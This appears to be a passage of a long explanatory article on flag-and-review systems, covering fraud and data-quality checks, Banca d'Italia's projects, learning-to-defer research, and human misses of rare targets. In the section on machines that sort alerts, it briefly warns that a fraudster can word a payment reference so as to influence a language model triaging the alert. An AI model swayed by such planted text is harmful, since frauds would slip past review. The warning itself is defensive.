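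Their formula also allows for reviewers' mistakes. If the reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time, the line for predicted-safe days rises to about 1.4 per cent. The system should then never refer a predicted-warm day, because a reviewer who overrules a correct warning causes a miss that costs 100, and the risk of this outweighs the benefit of removing false alarms.

### Rare cases and risky cases

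The cost rule requires the probability that a case is a problem, but a learned norm measures how rare the case is. Suppose one payment in 1,000 goes to an undertaker and one in 1,000 buys several hundred euros' worth of gift cards late at night. A system that scores only rarity would treat the two kinds alike. But if one in 5,000 of the undertaker payments and one in 20 of the gift-card payments are fraudulent, a bank that draws the line at a 1 per cent chance of fraud should clear the first kind and refer the second.

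A bank with enough past decisions can convert scores into probabilities, which is called calibration. It groups earlier cases by score and calculates the share of real problems in each group, or fits a smooth curve through those shares. But analysts have judged only the flagged cases, so the bank has no data below the old threshold unless it audits a random sample of unflagged cases.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. These thresholds did better than Chow's single threshold in classifying remote-sensing images.

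The river study shows how hard it is to estimate a probability near a 1 per cent line. Yu and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the chance that the temperature model was wrong, using six kinds of signal, including the disagreement between several models and the distance of a day's data from the training data. They compared it with Chow's rule applied to the temperature model's own confidence, on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards. The second model was slightly better at ranking days by their chance of error, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. Yet its overall burden was higher, equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day against 0.416 for Chow's rule. It referred 44 per cent of days, while Chow's rule referred 31 per cent.

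The researchers point to the shortage of data near the line. Their second model had to recognise risks of about 1 per cent after training on 1,195 days, of which only about 98 contained an error. A model can rank days well overall and still put the 1 per cent line in the wrong place. Another policy in the comparison caught 93 per cent of the temperature model's errors but referred three-quarters of all days. It cost 1.244 a day, more than twice the 0.596 of a fully automatic system that only adjusted its cut-off to the costs.

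Yu and colleagues also tested a rule that refers any day whose data lie far from the training data. When they moved the system to ten other river stations, this rule flagged every day. Referring every day to a person gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and could handle an unlimited number of cases. The measure of unusualness correctly showed that the new data were unlike the training data, but it did not help in choosing which days to review first.

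### The base rate

Most flags in the earlier payment example were false alarms because fraud was rare, and rarer problems make precision lower still. Take a million cases, of which 100 are bad, and a detector that flags 99 per cent of the bad cases and 1 per cent of the good ones:

| | Cases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 99 |
| Good | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Precision is 99/10,098, or just under 1 per cent. People who hear that a detector is "99 per cent accurate" tend to expect precision near 99 per cent. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces the problem with a medical test that has the same figures. A patient who tests positive for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

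The odds that a flagged case is bad are the odds before the flag multiplied by the ratio of the flagging rate for bad cases to the flagging rate for normal ones. Here the starting odds are 1 to 9,999 and the ratio is 99, so the odds after the flag are 1 to 101. Flagging all bad cases instead of 99 per cent of them would barely change this. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000 and raise precision to 9 per cent.

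Axelsson applied the calculation to software that detects break-ins on a small computer network. He assumed a million log records a day and two attacks, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that catches every attack needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70 per cent of attacks at the same false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls only to 58 per cent. That share therefore depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

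Whether a precision of 1 per cent is acceptable depends on the costs. At 20 euros a review, the 10,098 flags cost 201,960 euros to check. Stopping 99 frauds of 2,000 euros each saves 198,000 euros, so the detector loses just under 4,000 euros. But 1 per cent is an average, and the highest-scoring flags may contain one fraud in ten while the lowest contain one in 1,000. Raising the threshold until the flags nearest to it contain one fraud in 100 would turn the loss into a gain.

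The cost rule also assumes that analysts examine each flag properly, which becomes doubtful when almost every flag is false. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he turned to research on power stations, mills and ships. He concluded that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. If analysts begin dismissing flags without reading them, the loss that review prevents falls towards zero, and the calculation that justified a 1 per cent line no longer holds.

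*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. Waiting can help if more evidence arrives. In the example above, a second independent flag on the same account would multiply the odds by 99 again, to about even. But two flags are seldom independent. For example, a customer on a long holiday abroad will set off the same alarm every day.

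### The debit cards that Italian banks reported

Organisations seldom publish what happened to their flags at more than one threshold, but *Quality checks on granular banking data* (Zambuto, 2019) gives results for three ranges. The study, carried out at the Banca d'Italia, used the quantile forests described earlier to check the numbers of debit cards that banks reported issuing.

The data were about 18,000 observations from 213 banks, covering December 2014 to June 2018. Each observation was the number of cards that one bank had issued in one province at the end of a half-year. The central bank's existing checks relied on many acceptance limits that staff had to calibrate and update by hand. The new method predicted a range for each observation from features such as the number of the bank's depositors in the province, the share of them with current accounts, and the bank's total payment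 business. The team trained the model on earlier data, tested it on later half-years, and sent the values outside the range back to the banks, which either corrected or confirmed them.

The team tried two ranges between quantiles. It also tried a traditional rule that extends the middle half of the predicted distribution on each side by one and a half times its width.

| Normal range | Flags | Corrections | Confirmations | Precision |
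|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 99th percentile | 373 | 289 | 84 | 77.5% |
| 2.5th to 97.5th percentile | 489 | 312 | 177 | 63.8% |
| Middle half, extended | 457 | 292 | 165 | 63.9% |

Every value outside the first range also lies outside the second, narrower one, so narrowing the range kept the original 373 flags and added 116. The additional flags led to only 23 more corrections, so their precision, called marginal precision, was about 20 per cent. The last column doesn't show this because it combines all the second range's flags, nearly two in three of which led to a correction.

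At the first range, a correction took 1.3 checks on average. The 23 extra corrections at the second range took about five checks each. Under the cost rule, the second range is worth using only if a correction is worth more than about five times the cost of a check, including the reporting bank's time. Zambuto does not estimate the value of a correction or the cost of a check. Counting corrections also gives a misplaced digit in a large bank's figures the same weight as a trivial slip.

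The third range was harder to justify because it produced 84 more flags than the first but only three more corrections. Its precision was almost the same as the second range's, so precision alone would not have shown how few extra errors it found.

Recall is unknown because the team did not ask banks to check the values inside the range. If the data for the test periods contained 300 errors, the first range found 96 per cent of them, but if there were 1,000, it found 29 per cent. Its precision is 77.5 per cent in either case. The later full paper, *Quality checks on granular banking data* (Zambuto, Buzzi and colleagues, 2020), reports that the method found errors that the standard procedures had missed, but this does not show how many errors the method itself missed.

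### When flags exceed reviews

The cost rule treats each case separately, as if an analyst were always free. If a team can review 100 cases a day and the system flags 120, the backlog grows by 20 cases a day. After 50 working days, 1,000 cases are waiting, and a newly flagged case takes ten working days to reach the front of the queue.

The harm from slow review depends on what the bank does with a flagged payment in the meantime. If the bank holds it, honest customers whose payments were flagged have to wait along with the fraudsters. If the bank releases it after a deadline, a payment that no analyst has reviewed by then goes through as if it had never been flagged.

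*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates a system with such a deadline. Brazil's Pix network settles transfers within seconds, and the paying bank cannot reverse them. The bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 minutes at night, and in the simulation the money moves if no analyst has decided by then. The researchers took most of their traffic and recovery figures from central bank data but had to assume how long a review takes (a median of six minutes) and how often analysts are right.

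They compared a fixed rule with one that adjusts to the length of the queue. The fixed rule flags all transfers above one score and blocks those above a higher score without review. The queue-aware rule raises the score needed for a flag as the queue grows, and leaves all blocking to analysts. The table gives averages over ten simulated runs for each team size. Without intervention, victims lose 78 per cent of the money at stake.

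| Analysts | Flags that expire, fixed rule | Flags that expire, queue-aware rule | Money lost, fixed rule | Money lost, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 1% | 18% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 3% | 29% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 12% | 34% | 32% |

Under the fixed rule, losing staff causes more flags to expire than the lost capacity would suggest. The team set the threshold to produce enough flags to keep about five analysts busy. Four analysts should then be able to handle about 80 per cent of them, but 59 per cent expired. This probably happens largely because the simulated analysts always take the oldest flag first, so when overloaded they keep starting on cases that have almost expired.

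The results for money lost are less clear. With a full team, the fixed rule loses the least money, partly because it automatically blocks the most suspicious transfers, which the queue-aware rule never does. With four analysts, the queue-aware rule seemed better, but its advantage was no longer statistically clear after the researchers ran ten more simulations to check. They conclude that a staff shortage removes the fixed rule's lead, but they do not show that the queue-aware rule overtakes it. A rule with a fixed cut-off, an hourly limit on flags and no automatic blocking lost between 41 and 53 per cent of the money, more than the queue-aware rule at every team size.

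The timing of shifts mattered as much as the number of staff. When six analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52 per cent of the fixed rule's flags expired. When the same hours followed the daily pattern of transfers, 2 per cent expired.

If a team can review only k cases, it should choose the k with the largest expected savings. Yu and colleagues prove that each additional review then saves no more than the one before. Suppose a 1 per cent line gives a bank 400 flags a day, but it can review only 100. The bank raises the line until 100 remain and finds that the last of them has a 4 per cent chance of being fraud. Reviewing that case has an expected value of 80 euros and costs 20. The bank should consider hiring more analysts, because with its current staff it clears many cases that would be worth the cost of a review.

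In a live queue, each case an analyst takes delays the cases behind it, so the drawback of a referral changes from hour to hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) counts this delay as part of the drawback of handing over a case. It compares a system that learns as it goes with the best possible policy under the same queue, counting both the cost of expert review and the time cases spend waiting. The system gets feedback on whether a referral was right only after the expert has finished, so a long queue also slows its learning.

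### Learning to defer

Which analyst receives a case can matter as much as which cases are referred. Chow's rule uses only the machine's chance of being wrong. Learning-to-defer methods also estimate the human's chance of being right and give the case to whichever is more likely to decide correctly. If the model has a 70 per cent chance of judging a payment correctly, and two analysts have chances of 65 and 85 per cent, the case goes to the second analyst.

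Applied case by case, this would send everything to the best analyst. A limit on each analyst's workload makes it necessary to assign a batch of cases together. Suppose that Anna and Ben can each take one of two cases:

| | Anna's chance of being right | Ben's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 55% | 85% |

A system that assigns cases in list order gives case 1 to Ben, who is better at it than Anna, and then has to give case 2 to Anna. The expected number of correct decisions is 1.45. Swapping the two assignments raises it to 1.65. For hundreds of cases and dozens of analysts, an optimisation program searches for the best assignment.

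Testing such methods requires records of many decisions by identifiable people, and these records are scarce. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) found only two suitable public datasets with several real experts, one of 4,374 X-rays and one of 1,471 tweets. So they built a dataset from a million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, and 50 simulated fraud analysts with different skills and biases. The dataset limits how many cases each analyst can take from each batch, and some analysts are absent at times.

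The simplest method did best in the main tests. It declined the 5 per cent of applications with the highest fraud scores, assigned the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until they had no capacity left, and accepted the rest. Its loss, a weighted count of errors, ranged from 746 to 768 across 16 combinations of batch size and staffing. The two methods that tried to predict each analyst's mistakes had losses between 765 and 790, and the model alone had a loss of 918. The researchers suggest that the analysts' records contained too few frauds to learn from. Predicting mistakes helped when all the analysts had simple habits, such as following the model's score closely.

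The same research group had more success with a later method, described in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024). One model learns the behaviour of a whole team from records in which only one analyst has judged each case. In tests with nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average. It beat both random assignment and an earlier method in five of six scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive. The tests required the model and each analyst to take a similar share of the flagged cases, so they measured how well the method matched cases to people, but not which cases deserved a flag.

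The paper also warns that if a system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's record will look worse. The researchers suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would make comparisons fairer and show whether an analyst's performance had changed.

Several newer methods drop the assumption that an analyst's ability is known and constant. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns during operation who is good at which tasks, while staying within each person's long-run workload limit. Zhang and Rosewarne (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use fatigue curves from psychology to predict how a person's accuracy declines with the number of cases already handled. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, estimate an expert's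 current reliability from recent results. In a fraud team, a flag at the end of a busy shift could therefore go to a different person than the same flag in the morning, or stay with the machine.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real analysts. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) tested a standard method, which trains the predictor and the referral rule separately, on chest X-rays labelled by human experts. This method performed worse than the paper's own, especially on the dataset closest to clinical practice. The paper's method can give the expert the model's advice along with the case. The paper describes its test as the first of its kind on real medical annotations.

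Another difficulty for fraud teams is that evidence about the machine's accuracy arrives late and goes out of date. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes that a system act alone only in score ranges where recent random audits support it, and that analysts handle all other cases. Under this rule, a lack of recent audits increases the analysts' workload, so a bank has to reserve some review capacity for cases the system would have cleared.

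## How is a flagged case checked, and how often do analysts get it right?

To check a flagged case, an analyst needs evidence other than the score, such as an account's history, a telephone call or the books of the firm that sent the figure. Nobody can give a single accuracy rate for this work, because in many cases nobody ever learns whether the analyst was right. The most reliable figures come from laboratory tasks in which the experimenter knows the right answer. In those tasks, people miss a much larger share of problems when problems are rare, as fraud and errors usually are.

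### From flag to recorded outcome

The 3,900-euro electronics purchase is on hold while the bank's analyst reviews the file, which contains the customer's past payments, the unfamiliar device, the new delivery address and any earlier flags on the account. The analyst also needs the reason for the flag, because a score alone doesn't show where to look.

*Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems* (Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar, 2025) reviews methods for producing such reasons. Some methods list the features that contributed most to the score, here the device and the address. Others show the past cases that the flagged one most resembles or differs from. An autoencoder can supply the list of features with little extra computation, because its reconstruction error is a sum over the features. Both kinds of explanation account for the model's score, but neither establishes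 whether the customer has moved house.

The analyst looks for an innocent explanation and tests it by asking what else should be in the file if it is true. A customer who has moved, for example, will probably have paid a removal firm or changed the address on other accounts. A thief may have tried a small payment first or failed to log in several times. This is safer than looking only for a harmless explanation, because honest people do odd things for so many reasons that the analyst will nearly always find one. An analyst who phones the customer should use a number from the bank's old records, because a thief could have supplied the one on the order.

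The analyst then releases the payment, blocks it or asks for more evidence. A second analyst may review the decision. If each misses one fraud in five and their mistakes are independent, both miss only one in 25. In practice the gain is smaller, because they read the same file and a reviewer who can see the first decision is likely to agree with it. A bank that reviews only blocked payments can release honest customers' payments that were blocked by mistake, but it catches none of the frauds that the first analyst released.

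The last step is to record the outcome. The payment goes through whether the record says "customer confirmed the purchase by telephone" or "no evidence of fraud found before the deadline", but the first is much stronger evidence that the payment was legitimate. If the system stores both as "legitimate", the next model will be trained on unconfirmed cases as if they had been confirmed.

### How Banca d'Italia questions the banks

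*Applying artificial intelligence to support regulatory reporting management* (Benedetto, Crestini and colleagues, 2025) describes how Banca d'Italia checks the figures that banks and insurers must send it. The central bank has treated the collection, checking and publication of these data as one integrated process since the late 1980s, according to *The integrated approach adopted by Bank of Italy* (Casa, Graziani Palmieri and colleagues, 2022).

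Each report goes through three kinds of check. Formal checks test whether the data have the required format. Deterministic checks use fixed rules to test whether the figures agree with each other, for example whether the parts add up to the total. Plausibility checks use a learned norm, comparing the figures with past trends and statistical limits.

When a machine learning model flags a figure as implausible, a data manager, the staff member responsible for that dataset, examines the flag before contacting the reporting bank. The data manager then sends the bank a query with information that should help it understand the anomaly. The bank either revises the figure or confirms it and gives a reason. The data manager then accepts or refuses the confirmation. Benedetto and colleagues concede that the human step takes time but consider it necessary because the central bank has the power to demand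 corrections and must be able to show what is wrong.

The best figure for how often these flags are right comes from insurance. Insurers list their assets every quarter, and each asset has an identification code that should stay the same. If a code changes by mistake, the statistics wrongly show one asset sold and another bought. The central bank's staff trained a forest of decision trees to recognise the same asset in two successive quarters from features such as its value, maturity date and description. When they used it in regular reporting rounds in 2022, about 60 per cent of the cases it flagged were real anomalies.

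### When the party being checked gives the answer

Querying the bank is useful because the bank has the underlying contracts and accounts, and the central bank does not. But this check relies on the bank to find its own mistake. Confirming a figure is easier than revising it, which may mean tracing an error through several computer systems. A bank can also confirm a wrong figure in good faith, for example when an employee checks it against the same faulty database that produced it.

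This affects the precision figures for debit cards given earlier. Banks confirmed 84 of the 373 values that the first range flagged, and the study counted those 84 as false alarms. If ten of the confirmations were wrong, the true precision was 80 per cent instead of 77.5 per cent. Some revisions could also have replaced a correct but odd figure with a more ordinary one, which would lower the true precision. Nobody can tell which mistake was more common without independently checking the underlying records.

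Checking a flagged payment with the customer has the same weakness. A customer coached by a scammer will tell the bank that the transfer is genuine. If a thief has taken over the customer's phone number, the bank's call will reach the thief instead.

The data manager provides some protection by judging the bank's reason, and one project tries to automate that judgement. Zambuto, Arcuti and colleagues (2021), in *Application of classification algorithms for the assessment of confirmation to quality remarks*, trained a classifier on data managers' past decisions to predict whether a confirmation should be accepted. It uses the text of the bank's explanation, the type of check that raised the query, and reporting behaviour across the banking system. On a separate set of cross-checked cases, the classifier did about as well as the data managers, and Benedetto and colleagues report that it sometimes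 did better.

The result applies to recurrent confirmations, where the same exception comes up at many banks. Saving labour here is sensible because the data managers have already settled the same exception many times. But the classifier only measures whether an explanation resembles those that staff accepted before, and neither it nor the staff have access to the contracts. If data managers used to accept a plausible phrase without question, the classifier will too, and banks may learn which phrases get accepted.

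Cusano, Marinelli and Piermattei (2021), in *Learning from revisions*, predict a range for the loans that a bank reports. They adjust the range by an "imprecision rate", calculated from the bank's past errors and revisions, so that banks with many errors face a stricter check. The method detected errors better than older statistical models, with especially good results for loans to households.

This design is risky because the history consists partly of what banks have admitted. Suppose two banks each send ten wrong figures that the central bank queries. Bank A corrects all ten, while Bank B corrects two and confirms the other eight. If the data managers accept the confirmations, Bank A's record shows five times as many errors. The system will then check Bank A more strictly than Bank B, and Bank B's later errors are more likely to go unqueried. Comparing the figures with a separate source,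 as the central bank's staff did with AnaCredit and the balance-sheet statistics, reduces this risk if the errors in the two sources have different causes.

A third project used banks' answers as its measure of success. Its model predicts whether banks will confirm or revise queried figures on bad loans, and a decision rule uses the prediction to judge whether a new submission is good enough to publish. In 97 per cent of cases, the rule reached the same decision as it would have with the banks' actual answers. The model therefore predicts banks' replies well, but this result is weaker evidence about whether the loan figures were right.

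### What is in daily use

Benedetto and colleagues cover nine projects. In the abstract they count six as part of daily operations, but in the text they list five and say that the sixth, the classifier for confirmations, would follow within weeks of publication. One of the five had already gone out of use.

| Project | Position in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ranges adjusted for past revisions | In use |
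| Changed codes of insurance assets | In use |
| Economic sector of firms | In use since 2021 |
| Nationality of foreign shareholders | In use |
| Selection of stock exchange notices | Used for about two years, then dropped |
| Classifier for banks' confirmations | Due within weeks |
| Ranges for debit card numbers | Not in use |
| AnaCredit compared with older statistics | Not in use |
| Decision rule for bad-loan data | Not in use |

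Only the top two of the four tools in use mainly detect errors. The sector and nationality models fill gaps in registers, although the sector model also checks updates. Benedetto and colleagues say the three unused projects stalled mainly because the central bank couldn't spare staff from existing work. The debit card forest, for example, passed its test but was still not in use five years later.

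Borsa Italiana, the Italian stock exchange, published around 25,000 notices in 2020, of which about 4,000 contained information the central bank needed for its securities database. Staff had to look through more than 100 notices a day. A simple model selected the relevant ones more accurately than they did. About two years later, the exchange changed the format of its notices and the model stopped working properly. By then the exchange's website offered better-structured information, so fixed rules were enough and nobody rebuilt the model.

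Benedetto and colleagues conclude that staff training has to continue because methods change quickly, and that documentation matters because the person who built a model may leave. They want statisticians, computer scientists and experts in the data on the same team, since someone has to interpret flags that turn out not to be errors. They also warn that the most accurate models are often the hardest to explain to a bank that wants to know what it did wrong, and that an over-sensitive model produces so many warnings that banks stop taking them seriously.

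The paper makes cautious claims about savings. A single tool frees only a fraction of someone's working time, so an organisation sees a tangible benefit only after introducing several. The paper reports gains in efficiency and accuracy from the tools in use but gives no figures for hours saved or errors prevented. It recommends a simpler method if that method gives similar results.

### Rare targets

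The method in the central bank's Paper 927 relies on the data manager to catch the models' errors. Laboratory research on visual search gives an idea of how reliable such a person can be when real problems are rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background, a rough imitation of an X-rayed suitcase. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30 per cent when only one display in 100 did. They also answered "no tool" much faster when tools were rare.

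Later experiments have repeated the finding with letters, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training does not remove the effect, which studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found in radiologists and American airport screeners.

People are most likely to miss extremely rare items. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches by players of a game who looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item in luggage. Thirty of these appeared in fewer than 0.15 per cent of searches, and players found them only 27 per cent of the time, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. So even when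 fraud is fairly common in a queue, one kind of fraud can be rare enough for analysts to overlook.

A person can miss a target for two reasons, which signal detection theory separates. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person demands before reporting one. If H is the share of targets that the person reports, and F is the share of target-free displays on which the person wrongly reports one, then

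d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2,

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Take someone with a d′ of 2.5. At a neutral criterion of 0, this person misses 11 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 11 per cent of empty displays. At a criterion of 0.6, misses rise to 26 per cent and false alarms fall to 3 per cent, although the person is no worse at telling the two apart.

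When targets are rare, people mainly adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they need more evidence before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets in 1 to 30 per cent of displays and one with targets in about half. The criterion was stricter with rare targets by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

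The average of 1.8 is probably too high. Small studies reported larger shifts than large ones, which often means that weak results stayed unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also lacked the data to include more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their conditions. But the direction of the shift is hard to doubt, since they expect nearly all future studies to find a stricter criterion too.

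Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention rather than to a criterion that demands too much evidence. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. An analyst whose mind wanders may need a shorter shift or more varied work, whereas one who demands too much evidence needs a different decision rule.

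In the combined data, people who were told after every answer whether they were right shifted towards a stricter criterion by about one standard deviation more than people who got no feedback. This is probably because they kept learning that "no target" was correct. Without feedback, people who classify items one at a time can shift the other way, including milder examples in a category as it becomes rarer. A fraud analyst who soon hears from customers that almost every flag was a false alarm may therefore become too willing to clear cases. An analyst of suspected money laundering, who seldom learns what became of a report, might drift towards reporting ever more trivial cases. Both predictions extrapolate from pictures to case files, and the size of either effect in an office is unknown.

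Researchers have found few effective remedies for missed rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection of rare targets inserted short bursts of common targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. It also raised false alarms, as one would expect if it made people more willing to report a target. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding known cancers to the workload was no more sensitive than having two people read each image.

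### Does filtering help the reviewer?

The evidence that reviewers notice common problems more reliably than rare ones is an argument for management by exception, because a filter makes real problems more common in the queue. In the earlier example of 10,000 payments with 20 frauds, one in 500 of all payments is fraudulent, compared with one in ten of the 100 flagged payments.

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and that a filter flags 100 payments, including ten of the frauds. An analyst who reads all 10,000 payments and recognises half of the frauds finds ten. If the same analyst reads only the flagged payments and recognises nine-tenths of the frauds among them, the analyst finds nine after reading a hundredth as many payments. If the filter caught 16 frauds instead of ten, the analyst would find about 14. The filter's recall limits how many frauds the analyst can find,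 because the analyst never sees the ones it misses.

The assumption of nine-tenths may be too high. A queue with 10 per cent fraud still counts as low-prevalence in these experiments, and untrained people have missed 40 per cent or more of targets at that level. The innocent cases in the queue are also harder than average because the system flagged them for looking suspicious, whereas the empty displays in a laboratory are ordinary. Filtering could therefore both relax the analyst's criterion and lower sensitivity.

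One objection to filtering is that analysts who see only unusual cases may lose the feel for ordinary work that Strong and Miller's order processors relied on. A newcomer to the fraud team might never open the unflagged file of a customer who has simply moved house, and so might not know what such a file looks like. The visual search experiments cannot show how serious this loss is, because they vary how common the targets are and every participant sees plenty of ordinary displays.

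The case for filtering is stronger where the problems are familiar and the filter catches most of them. Analysts then need to recognise a known pattern, and a queue full of examples helps. To spot a new kind of fraud, an analyst may have to rely entirely on a sense of how ordinary customers behave. Mixing some cleared payments into the queue, without marking them, would maintain that sense while only modestly reducing the share of fraud. Adding 25 of them to the 100 flags would lower it from 10 to about 8 per cent.

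A very precise filter creates the reverse problem. When nearly four out of five flags lead to a correction, as with the debit cards, a data manager has good reason to expect an error and may press a bank to change a correct figure. The experiments suggest that the criterion moves steadily with the frequency of targets, although few have tested very common targets.

### Trusting the machine and ignoring it

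Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated two forms of it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. People with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. People without the aid monitored the instruments better.

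Management by exception builds in the first form, since nobody looks at a cleared case. The second form arises when a referral comes with a recommended decision. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong.

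As a precaution, a bank can have the analyst enter a provisional decision before the recommendation appears. This takes time, and an analyst in a hurry may enter anything to get to the next screen. But it leaves a record of how often the recommendation changed the analyst's mind, which the bank can compare with later evidence.

Too many alerts lead people to ignore the machine. In a 2022 study, Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, where staff watch an organisation's computers for attacks, and interviewed 21. Many of the alarms they called false were technically correct, because the software had detected the kind of activity it was built to detect, but an employee had a legitimate reason for that activity. These events were anomalies but not exceptions, and better anomaly detection would produce more such alarms. The study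 helps explain why staff complain about false alarms, but it had few participants, relied on their descriptions of their own work, and did not measure how many attacks staff miss because of these alarms.

An analyst with 60 alerts in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, without breaks. Checking an innocent explanation properly may take a phone call and an hour's wait for the answer, so the analyst is under pressure to accept whatever explanation the file offers. This overload can also strengthen automation bias. If the screen recommends "close as false alarm", agreeing is the quickest way through the queue and is usually correct.

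### Machines that sort the alerts

An organisation with too many flags can put another model between the detector and the analyst. The detector described earlier flagged 10,098 of a million cases, of which 99 were bad. If a second model closed 90 per cent of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the bad cases, analysts would receive about 1,094 cases, and precision would rise from 1 to 8.6 per cent. At 20 euros a review, this would save about 180,000 euros, while the five missed frauds would cost 10,000.

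The calculation looks favourable because it assumes an error rate for the second model, which is hard to estimate. Analysts don't see the alerts this model closes, just as they don't see cleared payments. If the model learned from analysts' past decisions, it will also have learned to close alerts about the kinds of fraud they used to dismiss. Only a random audit of the closed alerts would show how many involved real fraud.

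Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar observe that software has taken over much of the detection and interpretation of anomalies, while people still decide what to do about them. They argue for going further, with systems built on language models that would find an anomaly, investigate it with various tools and act on it without a person. They write that human specialists have narrow expertise and cognitive biases. Their claim that these systems could outperform people is a forecast, because it rests on a narrative review of 89 articles on such systems and more than 50 on anomalies, not on a trial. The review also leaves open whether a language model that learned from human writing and decisions avoids the biases in them.

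A language model could plausibly help investigate an alert. It could collect the account's history, summarise it and list what is missing, which takes an analyst several minutes, and the analyst could check the summary against the file. Letting the model close the alert is riskier because nobody may open the file again. The model also reads text that the suspect may have written, such as a payment reference or an explanation, and a fraudster can word that text to influence the model.

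Banca d'Italia has so far not used its language models on flagged figures. Benedetto and colleagues describe a prototype that answers banks' questions about reporting rules. They also describe research into whether a model can read the regulations and suggest new checks. A person can compare the output of either with the text of the rules. Benedetto and colleagues insist that no model's output should trigger the next step by itself.

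### An aircraft without a radio

The flagged items discussed so far, a held payment or a figure in a table, do not change while the analyst checks them. A supervisor of a changing process also has to decide when to step in and how much to take over. Dekker and Woods studied that decision in their 1999 paper on "free flight", a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, with controllers intervening only in exceptional situations.

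No such system existed, so Dekker and Woods invented incidents that could happen in one and asked experienced people to deal with them. For the incident they report in detail, they brought together four air traffic controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience, a pilot with 32 years' and an airline dispatcher with ten. The six studied the proposed rules in mock handbook pages, then sat in front of a still picture of a future radar screen and received a briefing like the one controllers get at the start of a shift. They could draw aircraft movements on the picture and had no time limit. The researchers filmed and transcribed the discussion.

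In the incident, two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft began to transmit 7600, the code for a failed radio. Its altitude reporting had also failed, and perhaps its collision-avoidance equipment. The crew had reported starting a climb just before the failure, so their last known altitude was not a reliable indication of their current one. The flight plan ended at the airline's home base, where the airline had its own mechanics, but the crew might prefer to land at the nearest suitable airport.

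The group couldn't agree on where the aircraft would go. One controller expected it to fly to the nearest airport, and another expected it to continue to its destination and circle there until its scheduled arrival time. The pilot doubted that most crews would head for home base. Someone suggested asking the airline's dispatchers for engine data, which might show whether the aircraft was climbing, but others thought this would take too much coordination.

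They then considered the possible interventions, beginning with the most drastic. One controller wanted to take command of all incoming aircraft at once and keep them five miles apart. The others objected that this would cause a scramble and might double the spacing needed. Asking every crew to announce its manoeuvres in advance would overload an already busy controller. Taking command of only the leading aircraft would leave those behind free to do as they liked, and might even steer aircraft towards each other. A general warning would help little, since nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do.

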